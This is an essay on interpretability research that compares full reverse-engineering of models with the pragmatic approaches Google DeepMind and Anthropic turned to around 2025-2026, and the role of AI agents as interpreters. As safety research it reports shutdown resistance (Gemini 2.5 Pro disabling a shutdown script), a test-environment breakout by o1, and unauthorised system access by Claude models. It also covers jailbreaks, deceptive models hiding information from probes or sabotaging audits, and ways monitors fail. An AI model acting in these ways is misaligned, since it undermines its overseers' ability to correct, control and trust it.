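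People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the humans chose most of the moves at first. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly winning by exploiting their opponents' human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click. Customers also usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it.

Gwern's other reason is that agents can learn more, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1 gram. Finding that dose to within a thousandth of a gram takes roughly 1,000 results if the doses are chosen at random. It takes only 10 if the learner tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, because ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024. The advantage is much smaller in many real problems, but Gwern gives examples of it from across machine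 learning. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

The best evidence that people can learn new concepts from a model supports Gwern on this point. The four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, which was trained by playing rather than by predicting. People who want the most advanced knowledge may therefore have to study a system trained to act, and the safety argument for predictors would not apply to that system.

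Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can learn not to act when acting does not help. This argument is about what agents can achieve with enough data, and Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and take more computing power to train. By contrast, the researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

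### Olah's conditions and the position in 2026

Olah mostly agreed with Gwern, but *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gives some conditions under which developers might still choose microscopes. They might do so if interpretability tools became much better, or if researchers started to value understanding models more than high benchmark scores. Olah founded the journal *Distill* partly so that researchers could get academic credit for explaining models. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study circuits in brains and cells.

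Even if the field did not change, a group with very good tools and a long lead might rely on microscopes while it worked out how to make agents safe, or until it gained an advantage that no rival could overcome.

These conditions do not hold in late 2026. Interpretability tools have improved but still leave most of a large model unexplained. Several companies are competing for the lead, and agents do much of the valuable work. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) attributes the shift to agents to business sense and user demand, much as Gwern predicted. It adds that developers cannot keep an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training it to be more effective tends to make it take more initiative. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

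Microscope AI remains more competitive in science, where people often want the understanding itself. Goodfire's finding about Alzheimer's disease, for example, is useful because researchers can investigate it without the model. But using models this way in science doesn't stop other people from building agents, so the danger that Olah's proposal was meant to avoid remains.

### Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

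Mathematicians have recently argued over how much an answer is worth without understanding. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier.

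The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions too quickly for this to happen.

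A week later, when the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. One example is the classification of finite simple groups. No individual can fully absorb its proof, which took decades and runs to thousands of pages. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with human work.

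The medallists draw the same distinction between getting an answer and understanding it, though they were not discussing microscope AI. In mathematics, people can often get this understanding from the proof, without looking inside the model that found it. Microscope AI would be most useful when a correct proof does not reveal the idea behind it, such as why the model tried one construction and not another.

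## Why leading teams now aim for less than complete understanding

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic spent years working towards a full explanation of neural networks, but both have now moved most of their effort elsewhere. They cite slow progress, a shortage of time, and problems in current models that a partial explanation can help with. Neither team cites a proof that a full explanation is impossible.

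### Google DeepMind's change of direction

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that they no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up, then conceded that in a strictly technical sense they were. But they thought they now had a better chance of achieving their long-standing goal of making artificial general intelligence go well.

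One reason was that by 2025 models showed behaviour that researchers had previously discussed mainly in theory, such as acting differently during a test, so people could study it directly. The team was also disappointed by how little ambitious work, including its own, had achieved. Enlarging a dictionary of features captured new concepts that had been part of the reconstruction error, which suggests that the error contains real concepts and not just noise. Self-repair made experiments hard to interpret. Important behaviours increasingly came from agents that write thousands of words and use other software, while most existing methods explain a single step.

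The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should show progress on that problem. For example, researchers who want to find hidden goals in future systems might practise on a model in which someone else has planted a goal. They try the simplest methods first and look for signs of success within about two weeks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

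The team's study of shutdown shows that researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour with simple methods, without examining its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied.

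This explanation did not cover every model. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the extra instruction. Google DeepMind's team could not investigate why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

The team said it could not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment. It called this work one bet among several, and argued for judging it by its results on practical tasks rather than by reconstruction error.

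### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, including studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

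Lindsey's first reason is that models increasingly reason without writing down their steps. A model can work out some steps inside its layers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. The more it can work out this way, the less its chain of thought reveals. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This trend could make reading the chain of thought less useful, though that method explained Gemini's behaviour with so little effort.

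Another reason is that Anthropic has real misbehaviour to investigate. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a configuration mistake let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. To check this diagnosis, investigators need to know what the model was considering when it acted.

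Lindsey concludes from silent reasoning that researchers urgently need better ways to monitor activations. Silent reasoning could also be an argument for complete understanding, since it makes a model's internals more important. But a monitor only has to detect a problem, which it can do without an explanation of the rest of the network.

One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output of a calculation responds to a small change in each input. The lens averages many of these tables, taken at different tokens, into one rule per layer for translating activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into groups, makes a separate table for each group and mostly discards the groups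 that give poor readings. In their tests, this version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The lens can show that a model represents "Texas", but not how the earlier layers produced that representation.

### Too much detail for a person

Several critics think complete understanding would be out of reach even with unlimited patience. A commenter on Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability asked what the goal meant, and considered it unattainable if it meant that a person could answer any question about a system. The commenter reasoned that reality is very detailed, an AI system absorbs much of that detail, and no person can hold it all.

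Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar argument from file sizes in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Producing such an explanation would mean compressing the model by a factor of about a billion. If this were possible, Hendrycks argues, the model probably did not need to be so large.

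Few people who want complete understanding expect the explanation to be short. Olah thought it might be as long as the Linux kernel. But an explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would contain about 170 million words, and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish it.

Hendrycks also argues that a short explanation leaves out edge cases, where many of the risks are. He cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task, but those parts performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. He would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and adjust them to make a model safer, than trace the model's circuits.

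*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not deterred by the difficulty of their work. This is a good reason to expect much more progress, but a weaker defence of complete understanding as a goal, because biologists can do useful work without ruling out an undiscovered process somewhere in the body.

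ARC's approach avoids the limits of human memory because an algorithm would read the explanation instead of a person, and a computer can handle a terabyte. But ARC is still stuck on its 432-parameter network, so nobody knows whether the approach can work for a large model.

### Ruling out structure nobody has seen

The commenter on Gao's essay also considered the more modest goal of answering one question at a time and looking up only the relevant details. This helps less than it seems to. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a coding model will ever lie about its test results, and finds and perfectly understands the circuit that writes the reports. To be sure of the answer, they would still have to show that no other part of the network can interfere with that circuit, which means knowing about all the other parts.

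Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, thinks interference of this kind is normal because neural networks "leak". Most parts are weakly connected to many others, and these weak connections affect how well the network works. In an invented example, a neuron receives 5 from one strong connection and either +0.01 or −0.01 from each of 1,000 weak ones. On most inputs the weak contributions roughly cancel out, so a researcher who ignores them will predict the neuron's total input well. But if an input makes them all negative, they add up to −10, and the total is −5 instead of 5.

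Steiner expects people to understand the large, obvious flows of information and miss the small ones. Audits would then find some problems, especially the most conspicuous, but could not rule out others. He wants developers to have good abstract arguments that a system will be safe before they train it. Interpretability researchers could then check the details those arguments depend on, instead of figuring out the whole system.

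Google DeepMind's team came to a similar view from experience. It thinks networks have some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also contribute to performance. The team's successes came from studying the readable structure, and it made little progress on the rules of thumb.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had once hoped people might understand everything important in a model. He no longer expects anyone to explain so much of a model that they can rule out deception in the part left unexplained. He doesn't think any other method will guarantee that a model is not deceptive either, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray anyone.

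Defenders of the ambitious goal can settle for less than certainty; ARC, for example, would accept a well-founded best guess. One commenter was once more optimistic about arguments of this kind, but came to think that self-repair, and attention heads that push against the right answer, make them hard in practice as well as in theory. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call such work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

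How researchers treat the unexplained part of a system matters more than what they call their approach. An ambitious researcher treats it as unfinished work, while Google DeepMind's team is willing to ignore it, or put a limit on its effects, if that is enough for the task.

### Whether there is enough time

Google DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five. If it does, a complete explanation that took 15 years would come too late for the first dangerous systems. The team says it would work in much the same way even if it had 20 years, because it expects research with frequent tests to make faster progress.

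A critic who replied to the announcement thought this way of choosing projects could prevent the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. The team accepted that the critic might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it suspects that curiosity-driven work already gets more than its share of effort because researchers enjoy it.

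People could also try to get more time. One reader of the announcement suggested that if the work takes longer than the field has, some researchers should move into policy and activism to slow AI down. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that limits on selling advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

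### What partial understanding can do now

One reason to settle for partial understanding is that it can still be useful. Nanda's main example is the linear probe, which can check for one kind of thought while a model runs. His team tested probes on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something it would normally refuse. The model still recognised that the request was harmful, but the jailbreak kept that recognition from leading to a refusal. A probe could therefore catch the request by looking for the recognition earlier in the network.

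Probes also use little enough computation to run on every conversation. A company would find it hard to accept a monitor that doubled the cost of running a model. But when the interviewer mentioned a success rate of 99.9 per cent, Nanda said people would probably be too impressed by it, because attackers had spent a lot of effort on getting past refusals but had had little chance to try the same with probes.

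He said he once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous success, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one.

Gao replies that researchers need knowledge that will still hold for systems very different from today's. He compares simple methods to changing a program's settings until it seems to work again. Someone who does this has no idea when the fault will come back. If researchers understand why a safety method works, they are more likely to know which changes will break it, or at least to get a warning.

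One of the simple methods researchers sometimes use is to write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Another reader of Google DeepMind's announcement expected this to work less well as models become more capable and learn to recognise it. A problem with Gao's argument is that it is hard to know which findings will carry over. Google DeepMind's team avoids toy models for this reason, as it suspects that much of what people learn from them reflects quirks of those models.

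Partial methods become even less trustworthy if developers use them in training. Suppose developers use a probe to detect deception in one of a model's activations, and penalise the model whenever the probe detects any. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the same information to an activation the probe does not read. The developers would see the penalty fall in both cases.

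A complete explanation would cover every activation, so the information could not move to an unexplained one. This is a strong reason to want a complete explanation, but it does not make one easier to get. Today's ambitious methods are incomplete, so information can still move to activations they don't explain. Developers can keep a tool out of training and use it only for checking, but if they discard every model that fails the check and train another, they will eventually select a model that passes, whether or not it is safe.

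### AI agents as interpreters

Many people who still pursue the ambitious goal hope that AI will do most of the research. Anthropic already used a model to label the features in its dictionaries in 2024. Cammarata wants AI agents to run far more experiments on neurons and circuits than people could. In a comment on Gao's essay, one supporter of ambitious work argued that an approach is promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour, even if it can do little today.

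The idea has attracted interest from the largest companies. In 2026, OpenAI talked with Goodfire about buying it or partnering with it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Agents clearly help with the number of parts that need describing. Suppose a model has 10 million neurons and an agent can describe each for 10 cents. Describing them all would cost $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Checking how every pair of neurons interacts would cost about $5 trillion at the same price, and some behaviours depend on more than two neurons. So agents would need a good way to choose which combinations to examine, just as human researchers need one now.

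Someone also has to check what the agents write. People could read a sample, but they could easily miss rare errors. If they checked 300 of the 10 million descriptions and found no mistakes, up to 100,000 descriptions, or 1 per cent of the total, could still be wrong. If an agent had deliberately mislabelled a single neuron, the chance of finding it would be 0.003 per cent.

Automatic tests can cover far more descriptions. Some of the tests Tigges and colleagues used compare a description with what the neuron does, so a description that only sounds plausible tends to fail. The tests still miss whatever the test passages leave out. testingthewaters adds that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' models, because those companies keep their designs secret.

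Descriptions of a model's thoughts are harder to check than descriptions of neurons. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay critical of the pragmatic approach, argues that a model that turns activations into text can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such inventions in their own descriptions.

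The agents might also be unreliable on purpose. If a model is deceptive, a similar model is a poor choice to inspect it. Nanda suggested that people could start with an early system, establish that it is probably not sabotaging their work, and use it to help check the next one, but he added "Or maybe not" because the situation is complicated. A single undetected saboteur could approve its successors, and if the chance of missing a saboteur were 5 per cent at each step, the chance of missing at least one over ten generations would be about 40 per cent.

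Agents are safer to use for work that others can verify without trusting them. A computer can check a proof line by line, whoever wrote it. Researchers can compare a mechanistic estimate with a model's measured accuracy, or change an activation and see whether an agent's prediction comes true. But these checks work best for behaviour that people can already produce. An agent's claim that no harmful behaviour exists anywhere in the model, which complete understanding was supposed to support, is much harder to test.

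### Amodei's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a brain scan for AI, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, and other faults. He was willing to bet strongly that a sophisticated and reliable version would exist within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he worried that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

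Amodei's goal is less demanding than complete understanding, because a scan can find most problems without explaining the whole network. It is also vague, because he did not say how to count problems or how often a method must succeed to be reliable, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

As of December 2026, the published evidence falls well short of showing complete understanding of an advanced AI system. In AuditBench, the tool that helped most in finding planted faults did not use the models' internals. Tools that read activations have helped explain particular failures after someone noticed them.

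Researchers have made progress since 2025. They can now turn a frontier model's activations into text, and Anthropic uses interpretability in the safety tests of its new models. But Lindsey still lists improving and evaluating methods for monitoring activations as work to be done. The team's change of direction may bring Amodei's goal closer, because finding faults is now more central to its work, but it is not yet clear whether his longer-term bet will succeed.

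### An ideal as a standard

Engineers compare heat engines with a theoretical maximum efficiency that no real engine reaches, so they know how much improvement is still possible and don't mistake the best engine so far for the best possible one. Interpretability researchers can use complete understanding as a similar benchmark, even if they never expect to achieve it.

Researchers who only compare methods can lose sight of how much all of them miss. The best method might succeed on every available task while most of the network remains unexplained. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging research by practical results creates this danger, because the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding. Google DeepMind's team anticipated this objection, arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for instance by asking researchers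 to predict what a change to the prompt or the activations will do. The team also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that openly admit to lying.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because anyone can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency, but interpretability researchers do not agree on how to measure the distance to complete understanding. ARC's surprise accounting gives a number only for tiny networks. Without an agreed measure, researchers cannot use the ideal of complete understanding to judge which of two partial explanations is better. It is therefore understandable that the commenter on Gao's essay was impatient with appeals to a goal that is probably impossible.

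Comparing a partial method with complete understanding can still show teams what the method leaves out. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through, provided they combine interpretability with other techniques. Suppose a tool has ten independent chances to detect a harmful concept. If the concept is among the 90 per cent that the tool can read, and the tool detects it 90 per cent of the time, the chance of missing it all ten times is one in ten billion. If the concept is among the other 10 per cent, the tool will miss it every time. A safety team therefore needs to know which concepts the tool can't read, and whether training has been making the dangerous ones unreadable.
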